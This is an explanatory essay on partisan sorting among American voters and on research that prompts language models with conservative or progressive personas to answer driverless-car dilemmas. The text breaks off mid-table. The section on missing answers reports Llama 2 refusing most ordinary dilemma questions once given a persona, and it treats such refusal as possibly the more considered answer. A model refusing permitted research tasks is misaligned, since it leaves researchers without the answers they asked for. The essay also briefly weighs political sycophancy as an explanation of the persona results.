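# Partisan Sorting and Political Personas: Testing Whether a Language Model's Moral Judgments Show Ideology or Role-Play

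## Partisan sorting, ideology and persona prompts

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's party and political opinions become aligned. In a well-sorted country, nearly all liberals belong to one party and nearly all conservatives to the other, so a person's party is a good guide to their views. Political scientists use the term mainly for what has happened in the United States since the 1970s. In 2025, researchers applied it to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. They told the models to be a conservative or a progressive, gave them driverless-car dilemmas, and reported "partisan sorting" in the answers. Whether the term fits depends on what sorting involves in people and on what a political label does to a model.

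### Sorting without polarization

Sorting is easy to confuse with polarization, in which opinions across a population move towards opposite extremes. An example with 100 voters shows the difference. Of these voters, 40 are liberals (scored −1), 20 are moderates (0) and 40 are conservatives (+1). At the start, both parties are mixed. The Democrats have 25 liberals, 10 moderates and 15 conservatives, and the Republicans have 15 liberals, 10 moderates and 25 conservatives, so the average Democrat scores −0.2 and the average Republican +0.2.

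If the 15 conservative Democrats and the 15 liberal Republicans now swap parties, nobody's opinion changes, and the country still has 40 liberals, 20 moderates and 40 conservatives. But the party averages move to −0.8 and +0.8, quadrupling the gap between them. The correlation between party and opinion rises from 0.22 to 0.89, where 0 means that party doesn't help predict opinion and 1 means that it predicts opinion perfectly.

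Polarization would occur if, from the same starting point, everyone stayed in their party but half of each party's moderates became liberals and the other half became conservatives. No moderates would remain, but the gap between the parties would be unchanged.

| | Democrats (liberal / moderate / conservative) | Republicans (liberal / moderate / conservative) | Gap between party averages |
|---|---|---|---|
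| Start | 25 / 10 / 15 | 15 / 10 / 25 | 0.4 |
| Pure sorting | 40 / 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 40 | 1.6 |
| Pure polarization | 30 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 / 30 | 0.4 |

In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the Stanford political scientist Morris Fiorina works through similar tables and adds the case where sorting and polarization happen together, as he believes they did in Congress in recent history. He thinks sorting explains nearly all of the gap between the parties' ordinary voters. Either way, a wide gap between two labelled groups is weak evidence of how strongly anyone in them holds a view.

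### Two routes to the same table

The thirty voters in the example changed party to fit their opinions. They could have done the reverse. If the 15 conservative Democrats had become liberals and the 15 liberal Republicans had become conservatives, the "pure sorting" row would come out the same, number for number. Two surveys of different people, one before and one after, could not tell these histories apart; it takes a panel, a survey that returns to the same individuals. (A country can also sort with no one changing at all, as older, mismatched voters die and younger, better-matched ones replace them.)

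Panel evidence cited by Fiorina (2024) in *Once More Unto the Breach* suggests that people more often change their opinions to fit their party than change their party to fit their opinions. Abortion may be the exception. Fiorina points to work by Robert Erikson, who found it the only issue of the modern period on which people would change party to match their position. On most issues, then, many people adopt the opinions of the party they already identify with, so a language model that follows a party label isn't necessarily doing something no voter does.

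### The American case and the argument over it

Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* gives the standard account of how this happened. In the 1970s both parties had strong liberal and conservative factions. Politicians in Washington then moved towards the ideological poles, and the public responded mostly by sorting itself between the parties. Only a small minority of voters became more extreme.

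The later numbers fit that account fairly well. Using the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, Fiorina finds that Democrats had as many conservatives as liberals in 1980 and now have about five liberals for every conservative. Over the same decades, the conservative share of Republicans rose from around half to nearly three quarters, while the country as a whole barely moved. The polling company Gallup put that share at 77% in 2024. Among all adults in 2025, Gallup reports 35% conservative, 33% moderate and 28% liberal, so a large middle remains. The national figures have shifted somewhat, though, since only 17% were liberal in 1992.

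Sorting also remains incomplete. About a quarter of Republicans say abortion should always be a personal choice, and a similar share of Democrats oppose stricter gun laws. Candidates, donors and activists are much better sorted than ordinary voters.

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz thinks this picture understates the public's part in polarization. He and Fiorina debated the question in The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013). Abramowitz used data from the American National Election Studies, which have interviewed voters around elections since the mid-twentieth century. Between 1972 and 2008, the correlation between voters' party and their place on a seven-point ideology scale rose from .36 to .66, and the distance between the average Democratic and Republican voter grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points. Fiorina replied that this is what sorting means, and on those two figures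 he is right, because the 100 voters above produce the same pattern without any of them changing their views.

Sorting alone cannot explain two more of Abramowitz's figures, because they do not involve party. The share of voters who placed themselves at the exact centre of the scale fell from 35% to 27%, and the share within a point of either end rose from 29% to 46%. Fiorina answered that the national shares of liberals, moderates and conservatives had hardly changed in a generation. The two may disagree partly because Abramowitz's percentages cover voters, while Fiorina's cover the public, including the many people who pay politics little attention.

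A newer study, *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026), measured polarization without party labels. It used an algorithm to divide survey respondents into two groups based only on how similar their answers on issues were, then measured the distance between the groups. That distance grew between 1988 and 2024, with the increase concentrated between 2008 and 2020. Because the calculation does not use party affiliation, people moving between parties cannot produce this result.

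Fiorina has a different objection to measures that combine many issues. If people who are liberal on abortion become more likely to be liberal on taxes too, combined scores spread out even though opinion on each issue stays the same. (In 1964, Philip Converse treated this kind of consistency across issues as the mark of ideological thinking.) But greater consistency alone should also narrow the spread within each group as the two groups move apart. The University of Cambridge, where most of the team works, says that only the distance between the groups changed. If the spread within them did hold steady, some opinions must also have moved outwards. The fairest reading is probably that there was a great deal of sorting, which both sides accept, and a smaller, later increase in polarization.

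### Sorting as a matter of identity

*I Disrespectfully Agree* (Mason, 2015) treats party as a social identity, closer to supporting a football team than to choosing an investment, and treats "liberal" and "conservative" as identities of the same kind. On this view, sorting brings a person's party and ideological identities into line, and people whose identities align should be more biased and angrier even if their policy views are mild.

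To test this, Mason used the election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to compare people who had the same ideological identity, similar demographics and equally extreme issue positions, but differed in how well their party matched their ideology. Bias, measured from 0 to 1 by how unevenly a person rates the two parties, averaged .10 among the poorly sorted and .26 among the well sorted. Anger at the other side's presidential candidate was .08 in the first group and .31 in the second. When Mason instead held party constant and varied ideological identity, the effects were smaller: bias went from .23 to .27, and the difference in anger could have been due to chance.

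Mason also followed people whose party and ideology became aligned between 1992 and 1996. Their bias rose from .26 to .38 and the share who felt angry rose from .39 to .74, but their issue positions did not become significantly more extreme. Only 105 people answered every question in that comparison, and Mason acknowledges that some of the increase in anger was due to the particular candidates.

The matching has two weak points. Mason's sorting score multiplies the fit between party and ideology by the strength of each identity, so the well-sorted group also contains stronger partisans, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of fit. Mason also matched people on how extreme their positions were, treating far left and far right as the same, which is looser than matching them on what they believe. Still, the panel result supports the same conclusion, and it would be odd if team feeling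 played no part. Mason describes an older experiment in which even an arbitrary label shifted people's judgments: those assigned at random to a meaningless "Group X" or "Group W" promptly judged their own group the better one.

### The label and the positions

If ideology is partly an identity, people can identify with an ideology without supporting its policies. Political scientists call the label people give themselves symbolic ideology, and the positions they take on issues operational ideology. In the United States, more people call themselves conservative than liberal, yet the majority takes the liberal side on most policy questions.

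Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Conflicted Conservatism*, trace much of this to one group. Roughly one in three self-described conservatives holds liberal views on both economic and cultural matters, and these "conflicted conservatives" nearly always outnumber the conservatives who are conservative on both. Almost nobody combines a liberal label with conservative positions. Ellis and Stimson take this asymmetry as evidence against plain ignorance, since people who did not know what the words meant would make mistakes in both directions. They argue instead that for many people "conservative" describes churchgoing or a traditional family life, and that these people carry the word over to survey questions about government.

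The asymmetry looks smaller at the level of individual issues. Claassen, Tucker and Smith, in *Ideological Labels in America*, asked 1,725 Americans for their positions on 14 domestic issues and then had them label each position. Of the positions people called conservative, 22% were liberal, while 14% of those they called liberal were conservative. The liberal positions that people called conservative were largely on Medicare, Social Security and education, programmes so popular that supporting them may not feel like taking a side.

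### What a persona prompt does

A persona prompt is an instruction, placed before the question, that tells a model who it is, such as "You are a conservative person". A language model generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so the instruction can affect the whole answer. The prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, so the same model can answer as a conservative in one conversation and as a progressive in another at the same time.

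People can become sorted by changing their opinions to fit their political label or changing their label to fit their opinions. In a persona experiment, the researcher assigns the label, so only the first is possible. There is also no earlier, unsorted population that the model came from. The experiment can show that answers match the assigned labels, which is the end result of sorting in people, but it cannot show the process that produces that result. It is even further from showing polarization, because very different answers from two personas are not evidence that a population's opinions have spread.

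"Conservative" in a prompt is also a vague, symbolic label, which people can choose without necessarily holding conservative policy views. A faithful imitation of the Americans who choose it would include a lot of support for Medicare. A model that returns the conservative position every time is imitating a narrower group, the people who call themselves conservative and also hold conservative policy views.

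### Three explanations of a partisan answer

Suppose a model favours cutting a welfare programme when prompted to be a conservative, and expanding it when prompted to be a progressive. One explanation is that training gave the model a standing ideology, a political leaning that shows in its answers whatever persona it is given. Another is role adoption, in which the model answers as the character in the prompt would. The disposition is then real, but it appears only when the prompt includes a label. The difference may also be noise, caused by random variation between runs and by details of wording unrelated to politics.

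These explanations predict different results when a researcher removes the label, rephrases it ("someone who usually votes Republican"), or contradicts it later in the same prompt.

| | Label removed | Label reworded | Label contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing ideology | The leaning remains | Little change | The leaning holds, at least in part |
| Role adoption | The difference between personas disappears | Little change, if the words still describe the same character | The answers follow whichever character the model now takes up |
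| Noise | The answers scatter as much as before | The answers shift in no steady direction | No steady response |

Rewording is the easiest of these checks and it detects noise, but a standing ideology and a well-played role both produce consistent answers across wordings. Removing or contradicting the label distinguishes the two.

Even then, it may be hard to separate ideology from role-play, because a model can have a leaning and also play roles. A model that leans left might understate conservative views and overstate progressive ones, so that both personas answer to the left of the people they are meant to represent. But a model with no leaning could produce the same result if it had learned an inaccurate picture of conservatives. If the answers without any label lean one way, that is evidence of a standing ideology, but it does not explain the difference between the two personas, which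 the labels created.

Role adoption can also be perfectly consistent. A barrister argues for whichever side has hired them, so anyone who knows the client can predict the argument. Similarly, a model could give the conservative answer every time under a conservative prompt and the progressive answer every time under a progressive one. That consistency would rule out noise, but it wouldn't show whether the model has political views without a persona prompt.

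Commitment, which the regularity leaves out, is a disposition that persists when the label is removed, extends to issues the label does not settle, resists contrary cues and shows in behaviour. People do not always meet that standard. The conservative Democrat who left the party but kept the same opinions had a commitment, at least by the first criterion. The one who stayed and adopted the party's view on taxes was loyal to the party but had little or no commitment on taxes.

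## The driverless-car study that reported partisan sorting in models

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave three language models 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas and assigned them a persona each time, such as an older person, a woman or a conservative. In the best of the three models, political labels changed the answers far more than any other label, and the team described this as partisan sorting. The dilemmas and the human answers used for comparison come from a very large experiment on people.

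### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, a car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors clicked on one outcome for each dilemma, and a session had 13 dilemmas.

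The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions. Nearly every dilemma is built around one of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit people or overweight ones, high status or low. The other three dimensions, which vary at random, are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

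For each dimension, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the probability of sparing characters with an attribute minus the probability of sparing characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scenario. If a player sees 100 dilemmas with women on one side and men on the other, and spares the women in 60, the AMCE for gender is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Human players scored 0.49 for sparing the young, which means they saved the younger group about three times in four, and only 0.06 for keeping the car on course.

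An AMCE of zero can mean that a respondent doesn't care about the attribute, or that they care a lot but in opposite directions in different situations, so the preferences cancel out.

### Fourteen personas and one prompt

Kim and colleagues generated their scenarios using the method from Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). Takemoto had turned the Moral Machine website's pictures into written descriptions and asked models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The study by Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and a small version of Llama 2 from Meta. These versions date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have long since replaced them.

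The 14 personas formed seven opposed pairs. One pair contrasted people aged 32 to 75 with people aged 18 to 21, and another contrasted a high-school education with a PhD. Others contrasted men with women, incomes above $80,000 with incomes below $10,000, very religious people with non-religious ones, and ten "Western" nationalities with ten "Eastern" ones. The political pair was "a conservative person" and "a progressive person". Every persona used the same template, and each model also answered once with no persona.

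To compare the two halves of a pair, the team defined a Moral Decision Distance (MDD). If a₁ to a₉ are one persona's AMCEs and b₁ to b₉ are the other's, then

MDD = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₉ − b₉)²]

The MDD is the straight-line distance between the two personas' preferences in nine dimensions, so it would be zero if their preferences were identical. A distance of 0.48 could come from a gap of 0.48 on a single dimension or from gaps of 0.16 on all nine. Squaring the gaps also removes their signs, so the MDD doesn't show whether they run in a recognisably political direction.

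For GPT-4o, the distance between the conservative and progressive personas was 0.48, while its other persona pairs stayed fairly close together. Among human players, the political distance was small, and age and gender made the most difference. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also showed large political distances, but they shifted under most other personas too. The finding that politics outweighs everything else therefore applies mainly to GPT-4o.

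The clearest political difference in GPT-4o's answers was on social status. With no persona, the model leaned towards sparing people of higher status, as human players do. The conservative persona kept that preference and the progressive persona reversed it. Kim and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that conservatives care more about authority. But the status measure in the published human analysis compares executives with homeless people, and an executive is more obviously rich than authoritative. The progressive persona's choice to spare the homeless person may reflect sympathy for the poor rather than any particular view of authority.

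The two personas also differed in how closely they matched people. Without a persona, GPT-4o's answers were 0.852 from those of human players as a whole. The conservative persona was 0.901 from human conservatives, and the progressive persona was 1.160 from human progressives, the worst match of GPT-4o's 14 personas. Since human conservatives and progressives answered much alike, the progressive persona probably accounted for most of the shift. In GPT-3.5, the conservative persona matched worse (1.077, against 0.994 for the progressive one) and was the only one of the 14 that left the model further from people than using no persona. All of these distances are much larger than the 0.48 between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas.

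### A treatment effect

The design supports a causal claim. The same model answers the same scenarios and only the label differs, so the label must cause any difference in the answers beyond chance. This is a treatment effect, like the difference in outcomes between patients given a drug and those given a placebo.

Because the experimenters assigned the label, the effect can't show sorting as it happens in people. They also never assigned a party, because "conservative" and "progressive" are names of ideologies. Kim and colleagues take the idea from Mason, whose subject is people whose party and ideology line up. A persona with one identity has nothing to line up. (The team also writes of "polarization bias", but the result isn't polarization either.)

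The prompt makes role adoption the expected result. After naming the persona, it instructs the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". A model that answered identically as a conservative and as a progressive would arguably be failing to follow that instruction. Kim and colleagues suggest that the result "could be interpreted as a form of political sycophancy". That interpretation is close to role adoption, but sycophancy usually means agreeing with the views of the person asking, and nobody in the experiment expresses a view.

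The political label may also have changed the model's answers for reasons other than politics. A model told only that it is conservative may also answer as someone older, more religious or more American. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) raises this problem with most persona research, which varies one trait and leaves the others uncontrolled. Its own experiment assigned six traits together. The driverless-car study tested its seven pairs of personas separately, so it can't show how much of the political effect would remain if age, religion and nationality were fixed.

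The results also depend on a single way of introducing the persona, an explicit statement such as "You are a conservative person", which Kim and colleagues list among the study's limitations. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying a persona, such as a user's name or an explicit statement, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The six generally agreed, but responses still varied enough to change conclusions about bias. The team warns especially against relying on a single, very explicit cue like the one Kim and colleagues used.

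### Who the human conservatives were

Much of the argument depends on the contrast with people, because an effect of 0.48 looks strange mainly when compared with human groups that hardly differ. Those groups come from an optional survey on the Moral Machine website, in which users placed themselves on a scale from conservative to progressive. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that they classed the quarter of respondents nearest each end as conservative or progressive and discarded the middle half.

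Both groups leaned the same way on all nine dimensions, even though leaving out the political middle should make differences easier to find. When the researchers entered six personal characteristics, including politics, together in a regression, none had an effect as large as 0.1 on any preference. So GPT-4o's progressive persona, which favours the homeless person over the executive, poorly represents the average progressive who played the game.

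The prompt may not describe the average progressive. The human quarter mixes people from many countries, where "progressive" can mean quite different things, and many users put themselves near the middle of the scale, so some members of each quarter may have had fairly mild views. They also differ in age, religion and temperament, and averaging their answers shrinks any preference that only some of them hold. The prompt, by contrast, describes a character only by their politics, and the model answers as that one character 10,000 times. A fairer test would have the model answer as thousands of detailed individuals, matched to real players, and average the results.

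Another difference is that the model gets its political label before it answers the dilemmas. Human players finished a session of dilemmas before the survey asked about their politics, so nothing prompted them to answer as conservatives or progressives. Awad and colleagues warn that answering the dilemmas may have influenced what people then reported about themselves. They think the risk is low, but higher for political and religious views than for age or income. To replicate the model's conditions, researchers would have to tell people to answer as a conservative would, and people asked to do that tend to exaggerate.

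The players chose to visit the site, and most were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, so they weren't a representative sample of any public either. Politics may influence these choices more among people who would never visit such a website.

### How much distance chance would produce

Two personas with identical preferences would still have an MDD above zero. Each AMCE is estimated from a limited number of answers, so the two sets will differ slightly by chance, and squaring the differences keeps them from cancelling out. Kim and colleagues give no margin of error for their distances. Their published response rates allow a rough one if we assume that the 10,000 scenarios divide equally among the nine dimensions and that the model has no real preference on any of them, which is when sampling error is largest.

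An equal split gives about 1,111 scenarios per dimension. If a model spares women in a share p of its gender dilemmas, the AMCE is 2p − 1. Its variance over n answers is 4p(1 − p)/n, which peaks at 1/n when p = 0.5. GPT-4o gave a valid answer, meaning a clear choice of one case, 97.4% of the time as a conservative and 92.5% as a progressive. That leaves about 1,082 and 1,028 answers per dimension. The variance of the gap on one dimension is then 1/1,082 + 1/1,028, or about 0.0019. The sum over nine dimensions is 0.017, and its square root is 0.13.

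| Model | Valid answers, conservative persona | Valid answers, progressive persona | MDD from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 92.5% | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 7.2% | 36.2% | 0.37 |

GPT-4o's distance of 0.48 is far too large to be sampling noise. Noise adds to the squared distance, and subtracting its estimated contribution leaves a distance of about 0.46. The actual noise is probably lower than that estimate, because GPT-4o has strong preferences on several dimensions and both personas answered the same scenarios.

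Llama 2, however, answered so rarely as a conservative that we would expect a distance of about 0.37 even between two identical personas. The same calculation gives only 0.16 for its two education personas, which answered much more often. Having so few answers therefore explains some of the apparent importance of politics in Llama 2 and some of the model's reputation for having the largest distances overall.

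The equal split is a simplification, since each of the six main contrasts takes up about a sixth of the scenarios and the three background features run across all of them. Social status may have far fewer usable scenarios, because the original human analysis excluded any that included a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal. If Kim and colleagues applied the same rule, only about one status scenario in ten would remain, or roughly 170 of the 10,000. With 170 scenarios for status and 1,670 for each of the other eight dimensions, the chance distance rises slightly, to 0.15 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Llama 2.

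The status result would be less certain, because with so few scenarios the gap between GPT-4o's two personas on that dimension would have a standard error of about 0.11. A gap of 0.4 would still be clearly different from zero. The reversal is harder to be sure of, since a progressive score just below zero might really be just above it.

### The answers that are missing

Kim and colleagues discard an answer if the model refuses or doesn't clearly choose a case. This is harmless if refusals are rare or unrelated to the dilemma's content. But if a model refuses mainly when children are at risk, for example, the remaining answers reflect its preferences about a set of accidents that involves fewer children.

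Refusals could have distorted GPT-4o's scores only slightly. If they were spread evenly across the dimensions, and all the missing answers on one dimension would have gone the same way, a preference near zero would move by about 0.03 for the conservative persona and 0.08 for the progressive one. Under the same assumption, Llama 2's conservative score could move by as much as 0.93 in either direction. Because 93% of those answers are missing, the published figure is almost no evidence of what the model would have chosen.

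The refusals are also a finding. Llama 2 refused or failed to choose about 93% of the time as a conservative and 64% as a progressive, a difference of 29 percentage points that the MDD leaves out entirely. Politics isn't the whole explanation, because valid answers also fell from 93% with no persona to 6% for the very religious persona, 11% for the male one and 17% for the female one. Assigning a persona seems to have triggered the model's safety training, more so for some personas than for others. Takemoto found that a larger Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers even without a persona, and he left it out.

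A refusal may even be the most considered answer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the forced choice produces much of people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally. Someone who thinks an executive and a homeless person should have the same chance cannot give that answer. Neither can a persona, and this matters most on social status, where a progressive character might well want to choose neither.

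### Case 1 and Case 2

A model can also seem to have moral preferences because of the order in which the options appear. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that Takemoto's scenario generator did not distribute characters evenly between the two cases. In about three quarters of the relevant dilemmas, choosing Case 1 meant sparing the larger group, the pets, the old, the high-status, the fit or the men. A model that always answered "Case 1" would score about 0.5 in favour of high status and about 0.5 against the young. The imbalance was total for two background features, passengers versus pedestrians and swerving versus staying on course.

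They rewrote the generator so that each type of character was equally likely to appear in either case, and tested eight models. Two versions of the OLMo model had almost no preferences on many dimensions, and one chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a large Llama 3.1 model kept some consistent preferences, though these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported. Trivial rewording still changed many answers. The large Llama model gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios, and the small Llama 2 that Kim and colleagues used never did.

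Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas goes further than their evidence. Inconsistent answers to a hard choice may only show that the model has no strong preference. The models did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, so they could at least follow the task.

Kim and colleagues say they followed Takemoto's method, so their scenarios may have the same imbalance. The distortion cancels out when one persona's results are subtracted from the other's, unless the persona changes how often the model picks Case 1. Suppose a conservative prompt raised that rate by 20 percentage points over a progressive one, regardless of who dies. The gap on each of the six main dimensions would be about 0.2, and the MDD from those six alone would be √(6 × 0.2²), or 0.49, which is almost exactly the published figure for GPT-4o.

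However, a shift like that would move all six dimensions by the same amount, and Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4o's political personas differ significantly only on social status. The order of the options is therefore unlikely to explain most of the GPT-4o result.

Extra Case 1 answers could explain much of the shift in the other two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Kim and colleagues report that, whatever persona they had, these models tended to shift towards favouring the fit, the high-status, men, pets and the old. Those are five of the six directions in which extra Case 1 answers would push them. The match is circumstantial, but it suggests that adding any persona made these models choose Case 1 more often. Rerunning the personas on balanced scenarios would settle whether it did.

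### Other models and newer ones

Larger differences than 0.48 turn up between models that have no persona. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models this way. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a score of −0.7, and the next favoured pedestrians at +0.7. That is a change of 1.4 on one dimension from a routine update, nearly three times GPT-4o's political distance over all nine. (The imbalance in the scenarios was total on this dimension, so a new habit of choosing the other case might account for part of it.)

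With no political label in the prompt, three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured people of lower status, at about −0.3. GPT-4o's progressive persona is therefore not unusual in sparing the homeless person, and the reversal alone can't identify a partisan answer. The label explains why GPT-4o, which normally favours people of higher status, reversed its preference.

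More recent work covers newer models but not political personas. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Takemoto compared 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models came closer to the average human answers, but a model ten times as large was only about 21% closer. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones. Large models differed less from one another than small ones did.

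These scenarios follow Takemoto's earlier method, so Oh and Demberg's objection may apply here too. Part of the improvement could come from larger models being less prone to habitually pick one case, which would bring their scores closer to people's without any change in their values.

The trend doesn't predict how a political label would affect a newer model. A model that has learned more about people might reproduce the small effect politics had on human players, so its two personas would give nearly the same answers. It might equally be better at playing whatever character the prompt describes, so the personas' answers would differ more.

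## Whether opinions fit together across issues

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas differed significantly on only one of the nine driverless-car dimensions, social status. A political ideology normally covers many issues, so if we know that someone is conservative on taxes, we expect to be able to guess their views on guns or health care. Political scientists have a standard way of measuring how often such guesses succeed. By that measure, the opinions of models' political personas fit together far better than real people's do.

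### What constraint measures

The measure comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964). Converse defined constraint as our success in predicting a person's other attitudes from one we already know. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive taxes and nationalizing industries.

To compute constraint, researchers code all the answers in the same direction, from liberal to conservative, then correlate each pair of issues across respondents and average the correlations. Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions. If 35 are conservative on both, 35 are liberal on both and the other 30 are split evenly between the two mixed combinations, the correlation is 0.4. If we know someone's first answer, we can guess the second correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

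Converse also described a dynamic kind of constraint, in which changing your mind about one issue makes you change your mind about another. Correlations from a single survey cannot show this, because the survey records each person's opinions only once.

### How few people reasoned ideologically

Most Americans of the 1950s had little constraint. Converse classified interviews from 1956 by how people talked about the parties and candidates. Only 2.5% were "ideologues", who judged politics by some abstract standard such as the scale from liberal to conservative, and another 9% mentioned a standard like that without relying on it much. The largest group, 42%, thought about which social groups a party would help or hurt. Another 24% mostly gave the parties credit or blame for good and bad times, and the remaining 22.5% said nothing about policy. (The ideological share has grown substantially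 since.)

Converse described a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working people against the rich. When an interviewer asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the man felt strongly that it should. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the question had told him what good Socialists believe. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what Socialists believe, so it would be unlikely to give the same answer in a socialist persona.

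People active in politics had much more consistent opinions than ordinary citizens. Converse compared ordinary citizens with candidates for Congress in 1958, using a correlation coefficient suited to ranked answers.

| Average correlation | Candidates for Congress | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
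| Between an issue and party | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Converse doubted that logic explained much of the consistency in people's opinions across issues. The Shakers, a celibate religious sect that withdrew from the secular world, prized labour-saving inventions, which surprised visitors who expected them to resemble the Amish. Converse argued that a small number of people put such combinations together and that everyone else receives them in "packages". People learn which opinions go together much more easily than they learn why. A model trained on political writing could pick up the packages in the same way, and knowing them would be enough for it to give very consistent answers.

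### Closer to party, barely closer to each other

Since Converse wrote, partisan sorting has made people's opinions fit their party better, but it has done much less to make those opinions fit one another. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) showed this with American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Across 47 issues, the average correlation between an opinion and party identification was 0.17 and rose by about 0.05 per decade. The average correlation between two opinions was 0.15 and rose by only 0.02 per decade. The correlation with party rose fastest for moral issues such as abortion, at 0.08 per decade, but their correlation with other issues rose no faster than it did for non-moral issues.

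Even people whose political labels suggested commitment often held mixed opinions. In 2004, 40% of respondents were Republicans, including those who only leaned Republican. Only 6% of all respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative, opposed abortion at least in part, and took the conservative side on both affirmative action and health insurance. Consistency increased faster among wealthier people and those interested in politics. The data end in 2004, so they don't cover the years when, according to Young and colleagues, polarization increased most.

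### Consistency between labels and within them

Opinions can correlate because a label moves all of them together, or because people who share a label differ from one another in consistent ways. A standard identity in statistics, the law of total covariance, separates these contributions:

total covariance = covariance of the label averages + average covariance within labels

Covariance measures how far two answers rise and fall together. Dividing it by the spread of the answers gives the correlation.

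In a hypothetical example, two issues are scored from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive), and half the answers come from a conservative persona and half from a progressive one. The conservative persona averages +0.8 on both issues and the progressive persona averages −0.8. Within each persona, the answers on each issue vary randomly with a variance of 0.36, independently of the answers on the other issue.

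The covariance of the label averages is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the covariance within labels is zero. Each issue has a total variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.64, a high level of constraint, even though the two issues are uncorrelated within each persona.

Very different populations can produce the same pooled figure:

| | Covariance between labels | Covariance within labels | Pooled correlation | Correlation within one label |
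|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of ±0.8, issues unrelated within labels | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Averages of ±0.4, issues related within labels | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Both labels average 0, issues related within labels | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If the model is adopting a role, the results should be close to the first row, because the label changes its answers on many issues at once. With the label fixed, its answers should vary only by chance between runs, and chance variation on taxes should not correlate with chance variation on abortion. Nearly all the consistency across issues should therefore come from differences between labels.

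In people, by contrast, most of the consistency between opinions seems to come from something other than party. If we treat Baldassarri and Gelman's averages as typical of every issue, an opinion has a correlation of 0.17 with party and only 0.15 with another opinion. Party then contributes about 0.17 × 0.17, or 0.03, which is roughly a fifth of the 0.15. Sorting by party could also account for the slow rise in constraint without anyone becoming more ideological. When the correlation with party grows from 0.17 to 0.22 in a decade, party's contribution grows from 0.03 to 0.05, and that increase of 0.02 is all the growth they found.

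However, the split cannot detect a leaning that shifts every answer equally. Suppose the model also has a standing leaning that moves every answer 0.3 towards the liberal end. The conservative persona now averages +0.5 and the progressive one −1.1, but the pooled correlation is still 0.64, because covariance depends only on differences from the overall average. A model could therefore lean heavily to one side on every issue without changing its constraint. If most of the consistency lies between labels, that would fit role adoption, but it would not rule out a standing ideology.

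### Personas compared with survey respondents

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) makes the fullest comparison of this kind. They gave models descriptions of real respondents from three American surveys, covering each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models then answered the survey as that person.

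The first survey came from the control group of a study of newspaper opinion pieces, with 622 people recruited online. They answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, from which the team used 856 people's answers to 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, guns and abortion. The third came from the control group of an experiment on news framing, in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

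The team tested Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took only the first survey. Each figure below is a multiple of the human value, so a perfect simulation would always score 1.

| Model and survey | Correlation across issue areas | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, opinion-piece study | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
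| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
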